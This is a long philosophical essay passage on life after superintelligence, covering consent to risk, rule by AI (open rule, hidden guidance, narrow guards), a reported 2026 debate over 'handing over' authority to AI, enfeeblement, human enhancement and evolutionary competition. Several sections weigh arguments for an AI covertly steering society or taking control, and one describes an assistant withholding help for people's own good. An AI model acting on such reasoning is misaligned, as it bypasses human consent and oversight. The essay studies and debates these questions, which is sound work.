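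Alexander asks whether zones with no way out at all should be legal. He calls it a tough question, and adds that arguing about such things would at least give people some real politics. The best argument for allowing them is that adults may risk their own lives, but they would be risking far more life than people do today. Suppose a climb carries a 1% chance of death. Someone with forty years left loses about five months on average by attempting it, while someone who could otherwise expect to live a million years loses ten thousand years. The second climber may be entitled to take that risk, but it would be reasonable to make her wait and ask her again.

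Her consent also covers only herself. The friend roped to her has to agree separately, and so does anyone who joins the party later. A parent of small children can't consent on their behalf to losing her, though the law already lets parents climb dangerous mountains. The objection about children is even stronger for another of Alexander's ideas, an Amish-style farming settlement where people would go hungry if the corn failed. The founders could agree to that risk, but their children would go hungry because of a game their parents had chosen. The children would need at least a right to food and, once old enough, a right to leave.

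Consent is even stranger if people forget that they gave it. Alexander imagines someone who spends a lifetime as Napoleon, with no memory of any other existence, and then wakes up in utopia. His purposes would feel natural to him, and he wouldn't know that he had chosen the difficulty himself. The soldiers around him would have to be either volunteers too or figures without feelings, since otherwise real people would die for his entertainment. And if he changed his mind during the retreat from Moscow, he couldn't ask for rescue, because he wouldn't know that rescue was possible.

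## How much a superintelligence should decide for people

If a superintelligence could reach fallen climbers, a mountain would remain without rescue only if somebody decided that the superintelligence should keep away. Similar decisions would arise over illness, war and bad government. People no longer have to solve the problems that a superintelligence takes over, but some of the problems it leaves to them will kill people.

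### From open rule to no superintelligence

Imagine a town on a river that floods, under four arrangements in which a superintelligence intervenes less and less.

Under open rule, a superintelligence governs and everyone knows it, as in Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario. In a town that floods, for example, it finishes a flood barrier before anyone asks for one. The townspeople still decide whom to marry, what to sing and how to settle a quarrel between two brothers, but their only public problems are the ones it deliberately leaves for them.

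Under hidden guidance, the town thinks it governs itself. An engineer comes across an old survey, the council approves a barrier by one vote, and nobody learns that an AI arranged both. People work on every problem they can see, as they do under Tegmark's protector god, but the AI limits how badly things can turn out.

A superintelligence could instead limit itself to preventing a few things. Tegmark's gatekeeper only stops people from building rival superintelligences. A broader guard would also stop nuclear wars and engineered plagues. In either case, the town would still be responsible for its own flood protection, and people may drown if the council delays building the barrier. People would also remain responsible for dealing with poverty and cancer, holding elections, and doing nearly all of science.

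If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, people keep all these problems and have to prevent the wars and plagues themselves. They also have to keep stopping every company and government from building one, which might be the hardest job. Less capable AI could still take over most paid work. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for choosing this arrangement that is unrelated to purpose. It predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. If this is right, the other three arrangements are worth considering only if someone finds much better methods.

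### The case for handing over decisions

In October 2026, Scott Alexander distinguished two views that critics tend to treat as one, as Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think AIs that share those interests might serve them best if they were in control. Alexander finds the second view plausible.

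The argument for letting a superintelligence decide is mostly about saving lives. Supporters think it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over control once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). They point to self-driving cars. Roughly 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If machines drove ten times as safely as people, insisting on human drivers would lead to about a million avoidable deaths a year, many of them among pedestrians who had no say in the matter.

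The argument is very strong for cars, because nearly everyone agrees on what a good journey is and the passenger still chooses the destination. It supports letting machines choose the means to ends that people have chosen. But a country's citizens disagree about what the ends should be. A superintelligence could work out exactly what a health service would achieve by spending more on hip replacements and less on premature babies, but the calculation wouldn't settle which matters more. In practice, means and ends are hard to separate, since whoever sets the budget also decides which patients get priority.

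Alexander goes further. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they might as well prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that it was benevolent enough. Even if someone could, a benevolent AI might respond to the prompt by handing most decisions back, if running their own affairs is part of what is good for people. People would then govern themselves with the AI's permission, and some would mind that even if the AI never withdrew it.

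### The Culture

The usual picture of life after a handover comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Parekh reports that Elon Musk considers them the best depiction of a future with AI, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once said the Culture came closest to depicting a good one.

Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* describes a humanoid civilization in which superintelligences called Minds govern the worlds. Its ships and habitats formed a loose federation because they needed each other's support to stay independent of states and companies. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale. The Culture's people have no use for money, live for about four hundred years in perfect health, and can release drugs from their own glands whenever they like.

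In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless". It meets that urge through Contact, an organization that studies less advanced civilizations and sometimes interferes in their history for their own good.

The best-known attack on this arrangement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's December 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*. One reader replied that humans need the Minds because people who seek power and military glory have been the main cause of the collapse of human civilizations, and only something like a Mind could stop them for good.

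History gives this reply some support, but it doesn't justify giving a superintelligence as much control as the Culture does, because one could prevent coups and invasions without also running the schools. Even in that role, it would bring a new danger. Human tyrants eventually die, as Stalin did after a stroke in 1953, but a superintelligence that turned out to be a bad ruler might last for ever, and nobody could overthrow it.

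### Why Yudkowsky wants the Minds off the field

Yudkowsky compares the Culture to Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's story, four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, but Aslan had raised an army before they arrived and could have managed without them. Yudkowsky thinks the children are unnecessary, and that the Minds make the people of the Culture unnecessary too, even though humans need to be needed.

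Yudkowsky doesn't think Contact solves this. The Minds could do its good works better and faster, so people who join it get "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". The good works would also end, since anyone who needs rescuing should be rescued as quickly as possible. He thinks life in the Culture should be good enough not to need good works to justify it, and that it has to change if it isn't.

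Banks was aware of the problem. In *The Player of Games*, the Minds send a champion player called Gurgeh to an empire whose politics revolve around an enormously complicated game. His playing helps bring the empire down, so he does make a difference, but the Minds planned this outcome without telling him.

*Amputation of Destiny* belongs to a series on what Yudkowsky calls fun theory, which asks what sort of world people would want to live in once its worst problems were over. The series summary, *31 Laws of Fun*, notes that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it. It recommends clearing out low-quality drudgery to make room for high-quality challenge, rather than abolishing work. It also warns that people should not be "the pawns of more powerful gods".

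Yudkowsky would still like a superintelligence, but one that isn't conscious and that stays out of people's way while they gradually grow into greater minds themselves. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests that the world could run on stable rules that are the same for everyone. Most of the benefit would come from choosing good rules at the start, and nothing would steer individual lives. For example, the penalties for mistakes could be more proportionate. A person who touched a hot stove would still get a painful blister, but someone who looked away for two seconds would not end up in a wheelchair for life. In the town on the river, the equivalent might be that nobody drowns but houses can still flood, which would leave the council with something to debate.

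Another of Yudkowsky's readers thinks the Minds would need people because they could gain from trading with them, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him. A third reader replies with an example in which one unit of resources can support either a Mind, which makes 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, or a human, who makes one of either. Two units could support two Minds, which together produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, or a Mind and a human, who together produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Trade makes people useful only if the resources that keep them alive couldn't support a Mind instead, so it is a poor basis for feeling needed.

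Living under a far greater mind isn't obviously demeaning, though. Yudkowsky says that Christianity has the same flaw as Narnia, but many Christians regard God's care for them as the best thing in their lives. They also have plenty to do, because God, as most of them describe Him, seldom does practical work such as repairing a bridge when asked, whereas the Minds do. This suggests that Yudkowsky objects mainly to the Minds supplying everything, and that the mere existence of something greater than us would do much less harm.

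A more recent reader proposes giving people heroic lives in simulations run by superintelligences. The other characters would be real digital people with little interest in status, designed to sincerely admire the hero and to be glad they took part once they learned the truth. This would meet people's need to be needed by creating others to need them. If those others are in real danger, a superintelligence has endangered them for the hero's benefit, and if they aren't, the hero has just another token role.

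### Whether hidden guidance leaves a real challenge

Hidden guidance is meant to avoid giving people cute little roles by keeping the superintelligence out of sight. Whether people still face a real challenge depends on what the AI does, especially on whether their effort still affects the result.

Suppose a chemist has a 60% chance of finding a cure if she works hard for ten years and a 10% chance if she coasts. Hard work raises her chance by 50 percentage points. If a hidden AI guarantees her a 95% chance either way, her effort makes no difference, and she has only the feeling of a challenge. But if the AI acts like a good teacher and gives hints that only a hard worker could use, her chance might be 80% if she works hard and still 10% if she coasts. Hard work would then add 70 points, up from 50 without help. An AI that only prevents explosions in her laboratory would barely change the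 original odds. Hidden guidance can therefore leave a real challenge, although she would be wrong about how much of the credit was hers.

Secrecy is a bigger problem because people can't consent to a government they have never heard of, or vote it out. They could also discover it, and a scientist who learned that an AI had been planting ideas in people's dreams might doubt even the ideas that were her own. Stable, publicly known rules would avoid both problems, which seems a good reason to prefer them.

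### What the patients are owed

Suppose the disease the chemist spends ten years on kills 100,000 people a year, and the AI has had the cure all along. If the AI withholds it for those ten years, a million people die. Almost nobody would let even one stranger die to keep a doctor's work meaningful, and letting a million die is worse. Yudkowsky's principle that people should be rescued as fast as possible also counts against withholding the cure, so it does not support the protector god.

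People could agree in advance to do without such help, but their agreement would have the same weaknesses as the climber's. A dying patient may change her mind, and children will not have agreed to it.

The AI could also provide the medicine without explaining how it works. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work, and researchers still study the question. The chemist would keep her challenge, though her work would no longer save anyone. Whether it would still have enough purpose is a separate dispute.

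A guard that prevents only catastrophes is in a similar position. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year. A war that killed as many in a week would count as a catastrophe, but malaria kills gradually and mostly in places where it has long been common. If the guard could end malaria but has instructions not to, it is hard to see how anyone could justify those instructions to the mother of a child who dies of it. Its designers could instead build it without the ability to cure diseases, but then they would owe her an explanation for that choice.

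Their one good answer would be that they didn't dare trust a machine with wider powers, since an AI that can remake medicine can probably do many other things. This justifies a narrow guard for as long as the distrust is reasonable. Once people had good grounds for trusting the machine, the only remaining reason to hold back would be to keep people busy, which wouldn't justify letting a child die. A trustworthy superintelligence should therefore at least prevent most early deaths. It could still leave people to handle floods, provided nobody drowned, along with elections, quarrels and most mathematics.

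### The dispute of 2026

AI companies argued publicly about this for much of autumn 2026. Microsoft had set out a position in September, in a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, and requires models to accept being shut down.

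In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. He added that people don't necessarily think this is good, but that "it is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the lecture, notes that the views are his own.

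Teslo's essay, published on November 11, opens with someone building AI at a large lab who shares that intuition. He told her that he didn't prefer rule by an AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. She describes this as a world of "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation whose direction is no longer ours". She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also finds almost no satisfying answers to how people would stay useful to one another. Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of the handover view, and that it is more common among people in core roles inside them. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her estimate is best treated as an impression.

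On November 25, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also listed past statements by Amodei, who had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and had predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had suggested that in one possible future economy, AIs might distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Mills contrasted these views with those of rival executives, including Meta's Alexandr Wang, who wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

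Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him.

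The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with what Amodei has said in public all along.

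Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task covers most of the remarks. A machine that drives a car or runs a laboratory isn't governing anybody. The distinction doesn't cover distributing resources, which is a large part of what governments do, but he offered that as one possibility and added that the distribution could derive from human values. The record shows that he is willing to delegate a great deal, but it falls well short of showing that he wants an AI to rule.

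On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

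Such limits would protect human control much better than they would protect jobs. Machines that were cheaper than people and only slightly better at every job would be enough to end most paid employment, so people could remain firmly in charge and still have very little to do.

Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no real alternative to a handover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that AIs that share human aims can stay ahead of those that don't, and keep the others too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. He thinks the only way to avoid a handover without doing something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. The executives may all sincerely want people to stay in control, but none has shown how people would control something much cleverer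 than themselves.

### Losing the capacity to care

People could also stop making decisions even if nobody hands over power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger "enfeeblement". As machines do more, people may forget how to run their own civilization and end up like passengers on a cruise ship. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people could lose the capacity to care about things, which is more basic than know-how.

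Rousse doesn't mean affection. Care in this sense is whatever makes things matter to someone, and it is morally neutral, so drug cartels have it too. It depends on four skills that weaken without practice:

1. Receptivity: being struck by something before working out whether it is useful, as when people fall in love.
2. Articulation: turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that others can act on. Once women had the phrase "sexual harassment", they could organize against it.
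3. Commitment: staking oneself on a person or project without any guarantee.
4. Coordination: making requests and promises, and repairing things when somebody lets the others down.

People can end up deciding very little even when no AI overrules them. Suppose two sisters disagree about who should look after their father, and their two AI assistants settle on a fair timetable in a second. Both sisters approve it, but they never have the argument in which the younger one would discover how much she minds always being the one who drives over, and neither has to promise the other anything.

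Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes feeling something like this loss while watching a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written. A friend of his who had never run *Pokémon Blue* spent a couple of days prompting Claude and set a record for the fastest computer-assisted run through the game.

Rousse argues philosophically and does not measure whether the four skills are declining. They plausibly need practice, as most skills do. It is less clear that people would stop caring altogether, since they might care about other things instead. For example, the sisters might have more patience with their father once freed from the timetable.

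The proposed remedy is to design AI that cares for people instead of catering to them. It would help the sisters say what they mean and leave the conversation to them. But Rousse, following the writer Brian Christian, accepts that good carers often act against what someone wants at the moment for that person's overall good. An assistant that refuses to draw up a timetable because an argument would be good for the sisters is acting, in a small way, like the protector god. The sisters should at least know it is doing this and be able to tell it to stop.

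### What self-rule is worth

Much of the disagreement is about whether it is worth losing some safety or comfort so that people can decide the matters that shape their lives.

Some people value self-rule only as protection, because rulers nobody can remove tend to abuse their power. They would have no reason to object to rule by a superintelligence that was certain not to abuse its power. Others value self-rule for its own sake and would lose something even under a perfect ruler. Amodei seems to hold the second view, since he replied that faster and more efficient decisions would not justify giving up self-determination.

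An eighty-year-old man who refuses to move into a care home, though he knows he is more likely to fall at home, is giving up some safety to keep control of his own life. Most people think he is entitled to do this, and the risk is to himself. But if a country insists on running its own hospitals and runs them worse than a superintelligence would, some of the people who die as a result will have voted against that choice or been too young to vote.

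People also have very little self-rule to lose in national politics. In an electorate of fifty million, one vote almost never decides anything. *31 Laws of Fun* contrasts this with ancestral bands of around fifty people, whose members had some control over their politics. Voters together can remove a bad government, but that power is mostly valuable as protection. Somebody who values deciding things for its own sake has more reason to defend human control of the town council, the family and her own medical choices than of the finance ministry. Keeping those decisions in human hands would also usually lead to fewer deaths than keeping national ones.

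### Exit rights and who enforces them

People who disagree about how much to give up for self-rule could live in different communities. One might ban superintelligence, another might let it only prevent early deaths, and a third might live like the Culture, with everyone free to leave. This is the idea behind liberal pluralism, and it answers part of the objection about patients. A woman who fell ill in the first community could move to the second and be cured, so she would not have to die because of the ban.

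A sick woman can use her right to leave her community for a cure only if she knows the cure exists, is well enough to travel, and can find somewhere that will take her and where she is able to live. In 1972, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. An Amish adult may leave whenever he likes, but with eight years of schooling he may find it hard to earn a living outside. In a rich world an income would help, though he would still be leaving everyone he knew. A small child can't leave at all, so even with exit rights, every community still needs some rules, such as a right to medicine.

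An open exit also changes life for those who stay. According to *31 Laws of Fun*, offering people a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if they never take it. Farmers in the first valley would know that they could end their hunger by walking for half an hour. That still seems better than locking the gate and keeping them hungry.

Somebody has to enforce people's right to leave their community. If each community polices itself, the worst ones will lock people in. A federation of human governments could send inspectors, but they could not force a community with its own superintelligence to comply. The obvious enforcer is therefore another superintelligence, stronger than any a community might have. It would have authority over everyone, including communities that wanted nothing to do with such machines, and nobody could leave its territory. Exit rights would still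 be a real compromise, because a superintelligence that only enforced them would leave people far more to decide than one that ran their communities. But people would have to trust it as much as they would any other enforcer.

The guard's job would also be hard because a community could keep its gate open but alter its members' brains so that none of them ever wanted to leave. To protect them, the guard would have to decide whether a woman who says she is happy there has a wish to stay that is her own.

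## Enhanced humans and continuing competition

Some communities would keep human effort necessary by holding superintelligence back. Effort might also stay necessary if people enhanced themselves until they could contribute again, or if they kept competing for land, energy and rank however good technology became.

### Becoming a cyborg

Danaher prefers a virtual utopia but also considers a cyborg utopia, in which people merge with machines to stay relevant in the real world. In an interview for FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he describes two kinds of cyborg. One has machine parts in the body, such as a brain implant that controls a robotic arm. The other, which he takes from the philosopher Andy Clark, is anyone who depends closely enough on a tool, such as a tourist following a map on her phone. Most people are already cyborgs by Clark's standard, but machines are still overtaking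 them.

Danaher also distinguishes between upgrading the abilities people have and exploring new ones. Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist, has an antenna implanted in his skull that turns colours into vibrations he can hear. He isn't competing with machines, and a superintelligence couldn't have these experiences for him. Danaher finds exploring new abilities more exciting than upgrading existing ones, because he thinks a utopia should keep opening new horizons instead of following a blueprint. He sees space as another source of new horizons, and draws on Ian Crawford, an advocate of human space exploration, who expects it to produce new science, new kinds of art and new political problems, such as how to govern a ship whose voyage lasts for generations. A superintelligence could presumably do the science sooner with probes.

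Danaher has several doubts about upgrading humans. People who now compete for jobs on education would also have to compete on implants, which might go only to an elite. The cyborg workers he could foresee were people in warehouses wearing powered frames to lift things faster, which is far from a utopia. He also points out that philosophers spent years debating mind-enhancing drugs that turned out to do very little. He takes seriously a warning that harsh conditions in space colonies could encourage tyranny. He is less worried that colonies would attack each other, because they would be a few light years apart.

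Superintelligence could make an enhanced person's own contribution unnecessary, a difficulty that Danaher's warehouse example doesn't show. Suppose a surgeon has an implant that plans each cut and guides her hand. If the operation would go just as well without her skill or judgment, the implant is performing it with her hands. Enhancement restores her usefulness only if her own contribution improves along with the machine's.

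### Growing into a greater mind

Yudkowsky goes further and proposes that people become the greater minds themselves. *Amputation of Destiny* complains that the Minds make the Culture's people unnecessary, and notes that these people don't seem to get cleverer in four hundred years of life. He thinks they ought to grow into Minds at "some eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", meaning one at which they flourish. People alive now would grow up first and then decide what sort of galaxy to create. People born later could start out as Minds, or have a temperament that kept them from feeling overshadowed.

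The gradual pace preserves challenge. A girl who struggles with long division at ten may struggle with calculus at eighteen, and each is hard when she gets to it. If she woke up understanding all of mathematics, she would miss the struggle of learning it.

Enhancement does less to give people a practical purpose. Julian Morrison, one of Yudkowsky's readers, thinks the Minds are hardly better off than the humans, because the Culture's real problem is "a lack of things for anybody to do". An enhanced doctor can solve harder problems, but she still has no diseases to treat if machines have already cured them all.

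### Whoever grows fastest

Another reader, Zubon, doubts that growth could stay gradual. The best rate will vary from person to person, and among six billion people somebody's will be "really really fast". That person will soon be able to do everything the others were hoping to do, and might not stay out of their way, even if the superintelligence that helped create such a person did.

Yudkowsky replies that this is a problem of coordination, and suggests either separating people who grow too fast from everyone else or slowing down their experience of time. Suppose Ana, the receptionist, and her brother both live as software. She doubles her abilities with every ten years of experience, and he doubles his with every one. If his mind runs at a tenth of her speed, each of them doubles once in ten calendar years. But he will have lived through only one year in that time, and she will seem to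 him to speak ten times too fast. A later reader objects that people would care a lot about how fast they ran, and that society would split into groups that could hardly talk to one another. Some people would also alter themselves to get ahead. Bringing everyone up to the same rising standard would avoid this, but then people could stand out only through luck or earlier fame.

Fencing looks better, because a genius on the far side of a fence doesn't take over the work in Ana's town, just as a brilliant doctor in another country doesn't take over her local surgery. But the fence has to hold against the fastest grower, and that requires something at least as powerful. The fast growers could also choose to leave other people's problems alone. But if people can trust them to do that, they could presumably have trusted a superintelligence to do the same, and Ana would have stayed useful without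 any enhancement. Growing would still benefit her a good deal, but it wouldn't be the reason people needed her.

### Whether she is still the same person

In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, a possible future self writes to a present-day human and describes himself as "a coming phase of you", like the full moon that follows a crescent. But the moon is the same object in both phases, whereas an enhanced mind might have very little in common with the mind it came from.

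If Ana doubles her abilities every ten years for three centuries, they end up about a billion times greater, though it is unclear what that would mean. She may remember her life a century earlier, and at that time she may have remembered the century before, but she may no longer remember the hotel in Porto. The philosopher Thomas Reid described a similar case in the eighteenth century. An old general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. Many philosophers would say that overlapping memories are enough to make him the same person throughout. By the same reasoning, the vastly enhanced mind would still be Ana.

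That may not give her what she wanted. She was worried about a life in which her friends from Hamburg didn't need her and nothing she did made a difference. If her later self has a great destiny but finds those friends about as interesting as ants, it's hard to see how the destiny answers that worry. It matters more whether the later Ana still cares about some of what the earlier Ana loved than whether she counts as the same person. Slow growth helps, because Ana can stop at each stage and ask whether she wants to go on. But to stay recognizable, she could have to grow far more slowly than machines improve, so she may have to choose between remaining herself and being useful.

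Someone can accept this by valuing continuity less. Parents are often delighted when a child comes to understand things they never will, and Ana might feel the same about the mind she becomes. But she would then be hoping for a worthy successor, and no longer for her own days to have a point.

### A world that is never solved

An enhanced person would have more to do if the world still had problems, and Schwitzgebel thinks it would. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* argues that Bostrom underrates competition. The argument has roughly six steps:

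1. Evolution requires only that traits pass from parents to offspring and affect how many offspring there are. It doesn't require genes or bodies.
2. Most high-technology futures will probably meet this condition. The first AI that can copy itself, and can bind its copies to a stable design, founds a lineage.
3. If copies appear faster than they disappear, the lineage grows exponentially. Where there are several lineages, or several branches of one, the fastest-growing take a larger and larger share.
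4. Resources are finite, even for descendants who use 99.99% of the energy in a region that expands at 99.99% of the speed of light.
5. The lineages therefore reach the limits eventually, and everyone has to compete for what there is, including those who never wanted offspring.
6. A future without this competition is unstable, because a single exponentially growing lineage is enough to start it.

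In such a world, someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy would find ten thousand other superintelligences with different plans for it, so the people living there would not be like bored, spoiled children.

The second and third steps are the easiest to doubt, because people have stopped behaving this way. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner extended the historical trend, in which growth sped up as population rose, and calculated that population would become infinite in about 2026. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, put the actual population at about 7.5 billion, compared with the 25 billion implied by the old trend. Families had shrunk as countries grew richer.

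Schwitzgebel suspects this is a lull. As Mullan and Haqq-Misra note, a "renegade" group that grows only slightly faster than its neighbours can invalidate a forecast within a few generations. If 1% of a population doubles every 25 years while the rest stays level, that group makes up about 72% of the total after two centuries. The Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, have grown despite losing many members. Bostrom (2009) gives their average as nine children per woman, though their families have become much smaller since that figure was typical. Children don't reliably inherit their parents' wish for a large family. An AI that could keep its copies' design unchanged would avoid that problem, so the argument is stronger for machines than for people.

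Machines could also multiply much faster. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that an uploaded human mind could copy itself almost instantly and the copy would need no childhood. The number of uploads might double in days. A population that started with one upload and doubled daily would outnumber the people alive today within five weeks, if there were enough computers to run it. No economy could grow that fast, and a welfare scheme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt.

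### Why space is not enough

Colonizing space would delay the limits without removing them. People can't spread outward faster than light, so the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Suppose the expansion starts in year 0 and the population doubles every century. The table compares later years with year 1,000.

| Year | Reachable volume | Population | Volume per head |
|---|---|---|---|
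| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1,024 | 1/128 |
| 5,000 | 125 | about 10^12 | about 1/10^10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 10^27 | about 1/10^24 |

Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, the volume grows a thousandfold while the population doubles 90 times. Each person would have about a trillionth of a trillionth of what people had before. Nobody could live on that, so population growth would have to stop long before then. A population that doubled only once every thousand years would stay within the limit until about the year 11,600 and then exceed it.

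The same thing happens with energy. To increase its energy use by 1% a year, a civilization that collects starlight has to expand its volume by 1% a year, and so its radius by a third of 1%. At a radius of 300 light years, the frontier would have to advance one light year every year, which is the speed of light. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates that a civilization starting from today's energy use would reach this point in about 4,400 years. At 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, it would take about 240 years. Anyone who stayed on Earth would meet a limit sooner, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. By the same calculation, 1% annual growth in energy from sources such as fusion would heat Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about a thousand years.

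These calculations prove that growth must end, but not how it will end. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes an argument by the physicist Colin McInnes that a civilization that reaches the light-speed limit on growth either collapses or agrees to restrain its growth. Schwitzgebel's argument points to a third possibility, in which the lineages keep crowding each other at the limit without any agreement.

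### Only one person can come first

Positional goods would stay scarce even if the population never grew. Schwitzgebel adds that control over other people would also stay scarce, since two people who want opposite things from each other can't both get their way.

Fame has a similar limit. If everyone spends an hour a day watching other people perform, the average person has an audience of one for an hour a day. More contests would let more people win something, but they couldn't all have a crowd. An audience of machines would remove the shortage only for performers who didn't care whether their audience was human.

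Competition of this kind needn't be about anything worthwhile. Bostrom notes that people show off partly to prove qualities that others can't easily see. This can produce beautiful things, such as music, or pure waste, as in the ceremonies where Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed great quantities of wealth to outdo one another. Display might become unnecessary if such qualities could be checked directly, just as a lender who can check a bank statement doesn't need to see a Rolex. Runners have a real reason to train harder, but if they all train twice as hard, there is still only one winner and nobody outside the race is better off.

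### Hard lives at the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson (2008) explores what unchecked competition might lead to in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, which imagines the edge of a wave of space colonization a million years from now. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and is available to nearly everyone, and that useful resources lie in scattered "oases" such as stars. Colonists send out seeds, ranging in size from a pollen grain to a battleship, which settle new oases and send out seeds of their own.

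Colonists who spend resources on luxuries fall behind, so after thousands of generations those at the frontier spend almost nothing on them. However many seeds an oasis sends out, on average one survives to settle another oasis. Life there is as hard as it is for most wild animals, or was for most humans through history. Hanson thinks the colonists could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in it.

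Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants, so most could live quite differently even if he were right. In his model, settlers who arrive first at an oasis can hold it indefinitely, because invaders would lose more than they gained, and those who stay long after the wave has passed can live in almost any way. Schwitzgebel, by contrast, expects the crowding to be most obvious near the origin. If Hanson is right about defence, a well-defended solar system could remain comfortable for a very long time, provided its inhabitants limited their numbers. In *Dreamtime Drift*, he expects our distant descendants in general to live closer to subsistence and to find our rich, fast-growing period quite foreign.

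### Could anyone stop the race?

Bostrom thinks only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. The singleton might be a democratic world government, a superintelligence or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. A country that limited copying on its own would lose ground to neighbours that didn't. According to Smith, *Deep Utopia* likewise argues that population has to be controlled across borders.

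A singleton wouldn't have to forbid all growth. If volume grows with the cube of time, the population can safely grow each year by 3 divided by the number of years since the expansion began, which is 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.03% in year 10,000. Where there was no new territory, births would have to match deaths. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) predicts the same for any space settlement that depends on life support. This rule would be severe for people who didn't age. If ten billion of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident every year, they could have only a million births a year, compared with about 130 million now.

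An authority would also have to be in place before the first fast colonists left. Hanson argues that a rich centre can overtake rebel colonists only while its technology is still improving. After that, it can't catch those who are far enough ahead. An authority established in time would be a good answer to Schwitzgebel's claim that peaceful futures are unstable, but it wouldn't help anyone who was counting on competition to give life a purpose. If it ended the scarcity, it would bring back the solved world, and people would again have to find something to do.

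Another reply is that abundance could make cooperation more advantageous than fighting. Schwitzgebel largely agrees. Cooperation often evolves, sexual selection might favour great benevolence or artistic taste, and superintelligences might work together on vast and beautiful projects. But cooperation doesn't make more room. Hanson thinks chains of neighbouring colonies might cooperate very closely to beat other chains. Life in such a chain could be both friendly and hard, and its members would have colleagues who depended on them.

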